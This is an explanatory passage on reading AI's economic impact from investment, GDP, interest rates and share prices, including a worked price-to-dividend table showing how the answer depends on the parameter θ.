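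Investment also overlaps with the growth it is supposed to predict, because spending on data centers counts toward GDP. An article published by the IMF (2026) argues that GDP figures therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution, while understating its wider effects because they miss productivity gains elsewhere. Total investment can also conceal a boom in AI spending and a slump in other investment. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports an analyst's finding that the rest of equipment investment was shrinking.

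In theory, optimism about AI could raise or lower share prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow in line with the economy, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its dividend, where r is here the interest rate and g the growth rate. Suppose impatience adds 3 percentage points to the interest rate and expected growth rises permanently from 2 to 5 percent.

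| θ | Price ÷ dividend at 2% growth | Price ÷ dividend at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5 |

Share prices quadruple, stay the same or fall by more than a third, depending on a number economists have disputed for decades. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer interest rates as a signal, and add that fear of extinction would also lower share prices. High share prices for particular AI companies are easier to interpret, but they may reflect market power or a larger portion of existing profits rather than faster growth across the economy.

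Comparing groups of shares might work better than watching the whole market. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggests looking for a widening gap between companies whose products AI makes more valuable and companies that AI would replace. Because both groups face the same interest rates, comparing them removes much of the ambiguity in the table. The gap would show which businesses investors expect AI to help or harm. It would show much less about total output, because the shares of a firm that loses all its customers to AI fall just as far in a stagnant economy as in one growing explosively.
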